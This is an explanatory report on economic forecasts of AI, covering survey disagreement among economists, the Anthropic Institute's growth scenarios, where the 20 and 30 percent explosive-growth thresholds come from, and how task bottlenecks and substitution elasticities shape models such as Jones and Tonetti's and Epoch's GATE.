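Disagreement between economists accounts for only about a sixth of the spread, and almost all of that share comes from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Economists also disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, with a quarter of them putting the chance at 6.7 percent or less and another quarter at 20 percent or more. But they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent changes the overall forecast by little more than a tenth of a point.

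The scenarios are broad, so two economists who both imagine rapid progress may have different AI systems in mind, and the breakdown would count this as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small. They also note that the survey may have missed the people in the AI industry with the most extreme expectations, so Cunningham could still be right about the wider public debate. But evidence that AI is improving quickly would probably not resolve much of the disagreement among economists, because most of them already allow for it and still forecast ordinary growth.

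### Three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate the growth that would follow from different assumptions about AI. Their September 2026 working paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Their three scenarios run to the start of 2030, and they attach no probabilities to them. They assume that without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year and TFP by 1 percent.

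| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of those actually done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
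| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| TFP growth over the past year | 1.2 percent | 2.3 percent | 7.3 percent |

The model is much more elaborate than Acemoglu's formula, but the same kind of multiplication nearly reproduces the model's TFP results. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of tasks, labor earns 60 percent of income, and the productivity gain is 123 percent, or 0.8 in natural logarithms. The product, 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.8, is 14.4 percent, compared with a TFP gain of 13.4 percent in the full model. The modest scenario comes to 0.7 percent by 2030, the same total that Acemoglu gets over ten years.

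GDP rises by more than TFP because firms add equipment, mostly computing hardware, to do the automated work. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. That figure depends on how easily the economy can add capital, which Korinek and colleagues have not measured directly. If adding capital is much harder than they assume, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent. If the supply of capital is unlimited at the normal rate of return, GDP is 43 percent above that path.

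All the scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. At that point, AI could affect 14 percent of tasks, judging by how people use Anthropic's model Claude at work, but was used for only about 10 percent of those, or about 1.4 percent of all tasks. Reaching 4 percent by 2030 would require a threefold increase in three and a half years, and reaching 30 percent would require a twentyfold increase. The extreme scenario therefore depends as much on adoption as on capability, and Karger's economists most often gave slow adoption as their reason for expecting little change.

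Korinek and colleagues place Acemoglu's and the OECD's estimates near the modest scenario. The substantial scenario corresponds to the more optimistic forecasts of 2023, such as that of Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, who expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to yearly labor productivity growth. Growth in the extreme scenario is far higher than in the other two.

Average growth in the substantial scenario is close to what the surveyed economists expect. GDP rises by 22 percent from 2024 to 2030, or 3.4 percent a year, and the economists expect 3.3 percent a year for 2025–29 if AI progress is rapid. The 5.4 percent figure is higher because it covers only the scenario's final year, when AI's effect is largest. Even in the extreme scenario, growth averages only about 7 percent a year over the six years, because the average includes the slower years before growth accelerates.

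The scenarios could be too low or too high. They leave out robots, recessions and financial crises. They do include AI's effect on research, as Acemoglu's critic wanted, but it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030 in the extreme scenario. The effect is small because physical tasks slow research in the model and new ideas take time to build up. Korinek and colleagues call it a likely lower bound because they omit some of the feedback between research and automation that produces explosive growth in other models.

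They also asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was GDP growth of 5.3 percent. Members of the public whom Karger and colleagues asked directly about growth said 2.4 percent, and 3.5 percent even with rapid AI progress. The gap is large, though the surveys used different people and questions. Perhaps people don't work out what their expectations about AI would mean for the economy, or perhaps, when asked about growth directly, they allow for obstacles that the model leaves out.

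### Ordinary growth is weak evidence about AI

Growth near 2.5 percent until 2030 would be only weak evidence against rapid AI progress, based on the economists' forecasts. Suppose growth in 2025–29 follows a bell curve centered on 3.4 percent if AI progress is rapid and on about 2.4 percent if it is not, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.4 points, roughly as in the survey. Someone who initially puts the chance of rapid progress at 14 percent should lower it only to about 9 percent after five years of 2.5 percent growth, and raise it only to about a third after five years of 5 percent growth.

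Ordinary growth in 2029 would be much stronger evidence against the extreme scenario, in which GDP grows six times as fast. Ordinary growth in earlier years would not be, because almost all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. At the time of writing, Korinek and colleagues could not rule out any of the three scenarios.

Even then, the growth rate would not show which assumption had failed. Suppose AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario, able to affect half of all tasks and more than double productivity on them, but firms still used it for only 10 percent of those tasks, as in mid-2026. By the same multiplication as before, TFP would be about 2.4 percent higher in 2030 than without AI. That would add roughly 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth from mid-2026, a smaller speed-up than during the computer boom.

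## What is explosive growth, and why are the lines drawn at 20 and 30 percent?

Explosive growth usually means GDP growth of at least 30 percent a year, though some researchers draw the line at 20 percent. Even the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, in which GDP grows by 15.4 percent in 2029, reaches only about half the 30 percent line. Both thresholds are round figures for growth far beyond anything on record, not points at which the economy starts to behave differently. In the models behind them, growth keeps rising if machines can replace workers, instead of settling at a new rate.

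### Where the lines come from

The usual source for the 30 percent line is *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, and Davidson asks whether it could grow ten times as fast.

*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), a shorter summary, shows how fast this would be. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes. At ten times the pace, it would have taken seven years. The 38 years between the first commercial mobile phone and 3.5 billion smartphone users would have shrunk to about four.

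Davidson wanted to know whether economics ruled out some forecasts by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She had defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives world output to grow at roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. This range is also meant to be about ten times the current pace of 3 percent. The multiple is loose, since 20 percent is less than seven times 3 percent, but her definition doesn't depend on the exact figure.

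The economist William Nordhaus uses 20 percent for a different reason. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) examines the idea, popular among computer scientists, that progress in information technology will eventually make growth shoot upward. In his theory, a singularity means growth that rises without limit. Nobody could observe that in finite data, so for practical purposes he defined the singularity as the time when growth crosses 20 percent a year. By then, he writes, the acceleration in his simulation is quite apparent. His tests use US data, so in practice his line applies to one country, while Davidson's and Cotra's apply to the world.

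Other definitions use doubling times. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 percent a year, almost the same as Nordhaus's line, and a one-year doubling means 100 percent. The economist Robin Hanson, who sees history as a series of jumps to faster growth, tentatively predicted that after the next jump world output would double every two weeks or less, a rate so high that the difference between 20 and 30 percent a year is trivial by comparison.

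As a threshold, a doubling time has one practical advantage over a yearly rate because it includes a duration, so a brief rebound like the one in 2020 would not meet it. When Davidson assigns probabilities, he also sets a duration, counting growth as explosive only if output per person grows by more than 30 percent a year for over ten years.

### What changes when machines can replace workers

Investment alone cannot produce such rates today. Davidson asks readers to imagine giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would benefit most, which would raise output. After ten billion laptops, another billion would make little difference because nobody would be left to use them. Capital in general has the same diminishing returns. If capital earns 40 percent of income, doubling all machines, buildings and software without adding workers raises output by only about 32 percent (2 to the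 power 0.4). Each further doubling is harder to pay for, so growth from investment fades.

Now suppose that AI systems and robots can do any job a person can. Doubling the capital also doubles the workforce, so it doubles output. Output becomes proportional to capital:

Y = A × K

Here Y is output, K is capital including the AI systems, and A is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year, which rises with technology. The economy saves a share s of its output and invests it, while a share δ of its capital wears out. Capital therefore grows by sY − δK, and dividing by K gives its growth rate:

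growth of capital = s × A − δ

With unchanging technology, output grows at the same rate as capital. If A is rising, its own growth comes on top.

Suppose a fully automated economy saves 25 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital each year and needs $3 of capital to produce $1 of output a year. Its capital grows by 0.25 × 0.333 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent a year, which is about as fast as the world economy grows now. Full automation therefore need not bring explosive growth, but it does mean that growth from investment no longer fades and that any improvement in technology permanently raises the growth rate. If A, here the output per dollar of capital, doubles, growth rises to 11.7 percent. In today's economy, a one-time doubling of A would bring a burst of growth that eventually faded.

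For capital to grow at 30 percent in this example, A has to reach 1.4, a little over four times its starting value. The average machine would then have to produce output worth its own cost in less than nine months. If the economy saved half of its output, it could take 17 months. Whether 30 percent is realistic depends largely on how fast an automated economy could build more of itself, which nobody has measured because no such economy exists.

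Technology cannot improve forever, but Davidson points out that growth would continue even if technology, A, hit a physical ceiling. The economy would then grow at a rate of s times the maximum A, minus δ, which could still be very fast if the ceiling is high.

The models don't require machines that replace people perfectly. The critical number in most of them is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which describes how easily one can take the place of the other. Below one, the scarce input limits output however much there is of the other, as with the laptops. Above one, capital can raise output without limit even if the number of workers never changes, and its share of income climbs toward 100 percent. The economy then behaves more and more like Y = A × K. (A single elasticity for the whole economy glosses over essential tasks that only people can do, which could hold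 growth down even if AI did nearly everything else.)

### When AI also produces the ideas

In the example above, technology improves for reasons outside the model. If AI can also do research, there is a second loop, in which new ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more AI systems, and those systems find more ideas. Working against it is the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. A common way to write this is

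growth of A = research effort ÷ A^(1 − φ)

where φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is below 1, research effort has to keep growing just to hold technological progress steady. Davidson uses an estimate of about −2, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues derived from US data for the 20th century. At that value, every doubling of technology makes the next 1 percent improvement eight times as hard (2 to the power 3).

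For growth to accelerate, research effort has to rise faster than the difficulty. In a model that Davidson adapts from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, this happens if

β ÷ (1 − α) > 1 − φ

where α is capital's share in producing goods and β is its share in producing ideas. The left side measures how strongly better technology feeds back into research. Doubling A doubles output at first. Some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again, and once capital has caught up, output has grown by a factor of 2 to the power 1/(1 − α). Capital has grown by the same factor, and research effort by that factor to the power β.

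| | α and β | Left side | Research effort after technology doubles | Difficulty after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly today | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.6 times | 8 times |
| Tipping point | 0.75 | 3 | 8 times | 8 times |
| AI does all the work | 0.9 | 9 | 512 times | 8 times |

(The last row leaves 10 percent for land and other resources that nobody can make more of.)

Today the feedback is much too weak, so steady progress has required a growing number of human researchers. With full automation it is far stronger than acceleration requires, and even a much more pessimistic estimate of φ would still allow growth to accelerate. Davidson thinks capital's share is unlikely to pass 0.75 in the next couple of decades on current trends, though it could by the end of the century.

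Automating research alone would not be enough at φ = −2. If goods still needed human labor, the left side would be at most 1, well short of 3, and growth would speed up only for a while. Davidson answers that AI researchers would probably find ways to automate the production of goods too, since that is itself a research problem. He adds that φ varies by field. Estimates for computer hardware and machine-learning software are 0.8 or slightly higher, so doubling the level of technology makes the next improvement only about 15 percent harder. AI might therefore improve very quickly in the fields that matter for building more AI, even if progress in most other fields stayed slow.

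### Nordhaus's simulation

Nordhaus leaves out the second loop and still gets explosive growth. He assumes a constant workforce, technology that makes capital 10 percent more effective every year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth passes 200 percent a year, the top of his chart. As Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* observes, the rate of innovation never changes in this simulation. Growth accelerates only because capital, the input that keeps improving, makes up a growing share of production.

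By year 80, workers' wages are growing by 200 percent a year, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital. The timing of the takeoff depends heavily on the assumptions, and Nordhaus notes that slower progress in capital would delay it greatly.

Growth crosses 20 percent in the simulation when capital's share of income crosses 80 percent. The connection comes from his growth equation, which for a constant workforce is

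output growth = capital share × (growth of capital + growth in its effectiveness)

With a capital share of 80 percent and technical progress of 10 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent a year if the capital stock grows by 15 percent (0.8 × (15 + 10) = 20). But the 80 percent figure depends on Nordhaus's assumptions. If capital's share stayed at 80 percent permanently, growth would settle at four times the rate of technical progress. That would be 40 percent a year with his 10 percent progress, but only 8 percent if technology improved capital by 2 percent a year. So a high capital share signals explosive growth only if capital is also improving very fast.

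### Six tests for an approaching takeoff

Nordhaus first circulated his paper in 2015. The 2017 revision has six tests of whether the US economy was on such a path, using data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015. Researchers at Stanford have since updated the tests.

| What should happen before a takeoff | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1, too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
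| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rises faster and faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Yes, though the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen | Positive |
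| TFP accelerates in industries that use information technology | No broad acceleration through 2014 | Negative |

The last test checks whether official statistics miss large improvements in computers and software. If they did, the industries that use computers and software would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs, and their measured TFP would take off, but it had not done so.

Nordhaus also looked at whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fall fastest. If they did, fast-improving industries would come to dominate the economy and pull up average growth. In US data since 1929, spending has shifted slightly away from these products, which has lowered consumption growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

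He concluded that the singularity was not near. Even the two positive tests implied that it was about a century away. Capital's share of income was around 40 percent, and at an increase of 0.47 points a year it would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The test based on information technology's share of capital implied a wait of more than a century. Davidson counts seven tests in the version of the paper published in 2021, of which five are negative and two suggest a very slow approach to the singularity.

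The capital-share test probably makes the takeoff look closer than it was. Nordhaus acknowledges that some of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or measurement problems. The test also counts the income of all capital, including office buildings and factories, whereas "capital" in his simulation means only information technology, with every other input lumped in with labor. Information technology alone earns much less than 40 percent of income, so by that measure the takeoff was further away.

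However, Nordhaus's tests show only whether computers were replacing workers fast enough between 1960 and 2014 to set off a takeoff. If AI makes people much easier to replace, the elasticity itself changes, and that change can't be predicted from earlier trends. Because of the test results, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed it for the second half of the century. The tests are more useful for monitoring than for forecasting, and Nordhaus partly intended them that way, as he hoped they would allow a "running scoreboard". In his model, capital's share of income has to rise a long way before growth reaches 20 percent, so a share that stayed near 40 percent would be good evidence that his kind of takeoff had not begun.

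### Accelerating for 10,000 years, steady for 150

Growth has already accelerated by a factor of about 100, which makes simple equations a stronger reason to take 30 percent growth seriously. By rough estimates, world output took around 3,000 years to double ten thousand years ago. Growth then took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and a few hundred years to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. If the next tenfold increase also came much faster than the last, growth would reach 30 percent within decades.

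David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Its median forecast for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. Taken literally, the curve reaches infinite output in 2047. Davidson doesn't think this discredits the model, because many good theories hold only within limits, and physical resources would stop growth long before output became infinite.

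He explains the acceleration by a loop much like the one for AI. New ideas, such as better farming methods, fed more people, and more people had more ideas. As evidence, he cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been cut off from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE is the same as their ranking by technology in 1500.

The obvious objection is that growth stopped accelerating long ago. US output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, with no upward trend in the rate. Roodman's model implies world growth of about 7 percent in 2020, more than twice the actual trend.

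Davidson accepts the facts but thinks his theory explains them. Around 1880, people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. More output no longer meant more people, so the loop broke and growth leveled off. AI systems could restore the loop, because an economy can turn output into more machines as it once turned food into more people.

This defense is reasonable, but if the loop has been broken since 1880, a curve that assumes it is still running cannot be used to date the next takeoff, and the forecast of 2043 loses its basis. The historical record can then support only the conditional claim that growth would accelerate again if AI could replace people. Davidson says much the same, and this claim relies on the models at least as much as on history.

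The ancient figures are also very uncertain. Davidson concedes that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 and then risen once, around the Industrial Revolution. Roodman's model still makes explosive growth by 2100 more likely than not if Davidson leaves out the data before 1300, but not if he leaves out everything before 1600. A single jump would be much weaker evidence that growth generally tends to accelerate, though it would still show that jumps can happen.

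Some economists object that 30 percent is too far outside experience, since even China's catch-up growth never stayed above 10 percent for long. Davidson answers that the same reasoning would have led someone in 1750 to rule out growth of 3 percent. His answer refutes the claim that explosive growth is impossible, but it doesn't make such growth likely, because the growth rate has risen tenfold at most twice in 10,000 years, which is a low base rate.

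In a 2018 survey that Davidson cites, economists expected world output per person to grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year until 2100, and all of them saw at least a 90 percent chance that average growth would be below 6 percent. The survey showed them growth rates from the 20th century and didn't mention AI or earlier history. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 10 percent or more. He got this by multiplying the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time, which he put at over 30 percent, by the chance that such AI then leads to explosive growth, which he put at over a third. In an appendix he settles on about 30 percent overall but adds that on another day he might say 15 or 60. His estimate of when AI will arrive predates every current AI system and is badly out of date, so his estimate of how the economy would respond matters more now.

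### What comes before 30 percent

A 30 percent line would give a late warning, because growth would have to pass through every lower rate first. Using world output would delay the warning further. If a country that produces a quarter of world output, roughly the US share, grew by 30 percent in a year while every other country grew by 3 percent, world output would grow by less than 10 percent.

How long the lower rates would last depends on the model. Davidson built a more cautious version of Roodman's, which starts from the growth rate the world actually has. Historically, growth has risen by about 40 percent on average each time world output doubled (from 3 to 4.2 percent, for example). Repeating that average step gives the following path:

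| Growth rate | Years until output doubles |
|---|---|
| 3.0 percent | 23 |
| 4.2 percent | 17 |
| 5.9 percent | 12 |
| 8.2 percent | 9 |
| 11.5 percent | 6 |
| 16.1 percent | 5 |
| 22.6 percent | 3 |
| 31.6 percent | – |

The whole climb takes about 75 years, which fits the median date of 2093 from Davidson's full model. Growth stays between 5 and 10 percent for about 21 years, then takes another 14 to reach 30 percent. Only about three of those 14 years fall between 20 and 30 percent, so the choice between the two lines hardly matters on this path. Christiano's four-year doubling arrives well before the first one-year doubling.

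AI could compress this sequence. In the earlier example of a fully automated economy, which starts with $3 of capital per dollar of yearly output, the timing depends on how fast technology improves:

| Yearly improvement in technology | Growth at the start | Years to reach 10 percent | Further years to reach 20 percent | Further years to reach 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 5.3 percent | 22 | 29 | 18 |
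| 5 percent | 8.3 percent | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 10 percent | 13.3 percent | 0 | 6 | 5 |

These times are measured from the point when machines have taken over all the work. Growth would rise from 3 percent to the starting rate during the takeover, and if that took only a few years, growth of 5 percent would give very little warning. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth takes off within about two years.

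Growth of 5 percent a year is also ambiguous, because US nonfarm business output grew by 4.8 percent a year from 1960 to 1973 and explosive growth did not follow. Growth of 10 percent would be much harder to explain without a break from trend. The United States has exceeded that rate only briefly, such as during the recovery from the Great Depression and the mobilization for the Second World War, and other large economies have reached it only by catching up with richer countries. Several peacetime years at 10 percent in a leading economy would therefore be strong evidence of a break, possibly a decade or more before growth reached 30 percent.

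Growth above the normal range would not prove that 30 percent was coming. Davidson gives about a 30 percent chance to explosive growth and about an 8 percent chance to output per person growing by more than 5 percent a year for over two decades but never explosively. On his numbers, an economy that broke out of the normal range would be almost four times as likely to go on to 30 percent as to stop short. Someone who expects the tasks that still need humans to hold growth back would reverse those odds.

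## How much automation would it take to reach those rates?

If AI did half of all the work in an economy for free, output might rise by a third or grow eightfold. The result depends on how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another, and on whether the people AI replaces can move to the remaining tasks.

### Why the remaining tasks hold growth back

A builder with unlimited free architectural drawings still needs electricians. Economists call a scarce step like wiring a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that a well-known version of this idea is named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

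How strong the effect is depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks instead of between capital and labor. Below one, output stays finite even if machines do most of the tasks for nothing. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the gain when some tasks become free and nothing else changes:

output multiplies by (1 ÷ r)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where r is the share of spending that goes to the remaining tasks and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 1, so making half of all tasks free doubles output. It works like a journey with two legs of an hour each. If the first leg becomes instant, the trip takes one hour instead of two, and no further improvement to the first leg can help.

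A doubling adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth if it takes 20 years, and about 7 points a year if it takes ten. Either would exceed the postwar productivity records, but both are far below the 20 percent threshold.

This calculation assumes that workers don't move between tasks. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) also calculate what happens if workers move from the free tasks to the remaining ones. With half of the tasks free, twice as many people can work on each remaining task, which doubles output again. In general, moving the workers multiplies the gain by another 1 ÷ r. The table shows the effect of making half of all tasks free, with the growth this adds in percentage points a year.

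| Elasticity | Output if workers stay put | Added growth over 20 / 10 years | Output if workers move | Added growth over 20 / 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.5 / 3.0 | 2.7 times | 5.1 / 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 3.5 / 7.2 | 4 times | 7.2 / 14.9 |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 7.2 / 14.9 | 8 times | 11.0 / 23.1 |

Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, so a fast transition is more likely to leave workers stuck, which partly cancels the advantage of speed. At an elasticity of 0.5, a ten-year transition with workers stuck adds 7.2 points, the same as a twenty-year transition with workers moving.

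The elasticity of substitution between tasks matters even more, and it is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range, 0.45 to 0.87, from estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor in the US economy. If workers did not switch tasks, making half of all tasks free would multiply output by 1.8 at the bottom of that range and by about 100 at the top. Jones and Tonetti mainly use 0.3, which is below that range. In their model, the elasticity between tasks differs from the one between capital and labor because firms also respond to cheap capital by automating more tasks.

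With elasticities that low, even large advances in automation add little to GDP. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. If AI did half of all paid work, or about a third of GDP, for free, output would rise by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. Conversable Economist reports a later calculation in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by only 19 percent, which is what the formula gives at an elasticity of 0.2.

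We can also solve the formula for the share of tasks that would have to become free within ten years to sustain a given growth rate. The next table shows these shares, assuming the economy would otherwise grow by 3 percent a year.

| Growth for ten years | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
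| 5 percent | 17 percent | 9 percent | 36 percent | 13 percent |
| 10 percent | 48 percent | 28 percent | 78 percent | 37 percent |
| 20 percent | 78 percent | 53 percent | 97 percent | 66 percent |
| 30 percent | 90 percent | 69 percent | 99.6 percent | 80 percent |

These shares could be too low because they are calculated as if machines could do unlimited amounts of the free tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI only added nine times today's input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. The shares could also be too high because the formula leaves out the extra investment and research that higher output would pay for.

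### Why a booming sector fades from GDP

The same effect appears in GDP growth. A sector's contribution to GDP growth is its share of spending multiplied by its own growth rate, so a sector with 10 percent of spending that grows by 30 percent a year adds 3 points. But its product also gets cheaper, and if the price falls faster than demand grows, the sector's share of spending shrinks. If the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year and the elasticity is 0.5, the sector's share drops from 10 percent to about 1 percent after ten years. The sector then adds only 0.3 points to GDP growth, even though it is still growing by 30 percent a year.

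Computers have followed this pattern. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) shows that information technology's share of US output has stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5 percent since 1985, even though a phone now holds 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s. Benjamin Jones gives the example of corn in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of it in 12 hours with one machine, which mattered little for GDP because corn had become so cheap.

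Very fast growth in AI services is therefore weak evidence of a break from trend. It would be stronger evidence if AI's share of spending also held steady or rose.

### Two paths from past automation

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti had to measure how much automation had already taken place. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They call this measurement "heroic". By this count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

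They find that productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster on the tasks that machines do than on those that people do. Most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at what they already did, the United States would have missed at least 87 percent of its later TFP growth. (Halving the measured pace of automation shrinks the productivity gap to almost nothing, so these results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgment.)

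Their model of the future has a research loop like Davidson's, in which better machines also take over more tasks. They run it at two speeds. In the slow version, machines improve at the rate they have across private business, and growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the fast version, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, and growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In a newer calibration that Charles Jones presented in May 2026, the fast version starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 13 percent by 2040.

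The United States has clearly not been on the fast path so far, so that path's timing is already wrong. But it still shows how gradual an acceleration can be when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Income on this path becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people, but growth still takes about two decades to climb from 4 to 10 percent.

Whether growth eventually explodes in the model depends on the strength of the loop, which is roughly

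(yearly improvement in human work + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ GDP growth

Growth explodes if the ratio is above 1. In the slow version, people get 0.5 percent better at their work each year, machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks, and GDP grows by 3 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, the ratio is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3)) ÷ 3, or just under 1. In the fast version, the automation rate is 4 percent and the ratio is about 2. Raising the elasticity in the slow version to 0.5 would raise the ratio to 1.3. Economists disagree about the elasticity, and a modest change in it would be enough to turn gradual growth into an explosion.

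In the slow version, it is also hard to predict the long-run future from growth rates. Jones and Tonetti consider three scenarios. Growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, and it falls toward 0.5 percent a year if people must always do 3 percent of the tasks. In the third, human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear. Growth is nearly the same in all three scenarios for the next 75 years.

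### Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gets much faster growth from *GATE* (2025), a model that also treats tasks as poor substitutes for one another. The model simulates investment in chips and AI research, and the split of computing power between training AI systems and running them. As the systems improve, they take over more tasks, so the supply of labor can grow as fast as the world can build chips and write better software.

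Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, world output grows by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do about 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho consider the default far too aggressive because it produces 23 percent growth in 2027, so they added three frictions: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so do less of it, investors don't know whether AI will ever automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still about 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

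These rates look too high for so little automation, and they could not last without more. At GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, the earlier formula implies that making 30 percent of tasks free multiplies output by 1.7 if workers stay in their current tasks and by 2.5 if they move to others. Leaving aside extra investment, that is enough for three to five years of 20 percent growth. GATE reaches 20 percent because AI is automating tasks very quickly at that point. Growth in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario is high for much the same reason.

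The speed of automation can therefore matter more than the share of tasks automated so far. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can similarly keep accelerating despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

GATE's least believable number is its investment. The optimal AI investment in the model for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output, because AI that could do all human work would capture much of the $50 trillion that workers earn each year. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project was a $500 billion commitment. Adding the first two frictions lowers the share only to about 15 percent. Potlogea and Ho say they cannot pin down the reason for the gap between modeled and actual investment, and that investors may see problems that the model leaves out. If so, its growth rates are too high as well.

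### What separates the two models

Some of the gap comes from the elasticity. Making half of all tasks free while workers stay in place multiplies output by 1.3 at Jones and Tonetti's value and by 2.9 at Epoch's. But Jones and Tonetti's two paths use the same elasticity and still differ widely by 2040, so the pace of automation must also matter a great deal.

That pace comes from history in Jones and Tonetti's model and from forecasts about AI in GATE. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. The model assumes that new ideas improve all tasks at once, although firms would have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. It also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Nor does it include digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, which are the main source of growth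 in GATE.

Jones and Tonetti's 81 percent isn't comparable to Epoch's 40 percent because tasks are counted differently in the two models. Jones and Tonetti include every task machines have taken over, including those automated long before computers.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to different expectations about robots. Jones and Tonetti expect that for decades people will still do work such as rewiring old buildings and sitting up with confused dementia patients. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Energy and other physical inputs, rather than human labor, would then be the weak links. This position is coherent, but it assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical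 ones.

GATE doesn't settle how much automation it would take, because it leaves out the difficulty of building robots and the slow spread of new technology through firms. It also leaves out ordinary TFP growth, and including that would raise its results.

### Benjamin Jones against Davidson

The argument about bottlenecks predates both models. Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report, thinks growth of 30 percent is very unlikely. He doubts that automating a task is enough, because more machines don't always give people more of what they want. Self-driving cars would free the drivers but wouldn't get anyone to work sooner, and more of them might make traffic worse. Faster travel requires new inventions, and even a brilliant AI might have to wait years for someone to build the particle accelerator needed to test its theories.

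Davidson replied that output could rise enormously without new inventions or infrastructure. World output per person is about $10,000 a year, while some people consume more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output by 100, and doing so over 18 years would require growth of about 30 percent a year. Jones answered that poor countries are poor largely because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and that he had seen no argument that AI would fix those problems.

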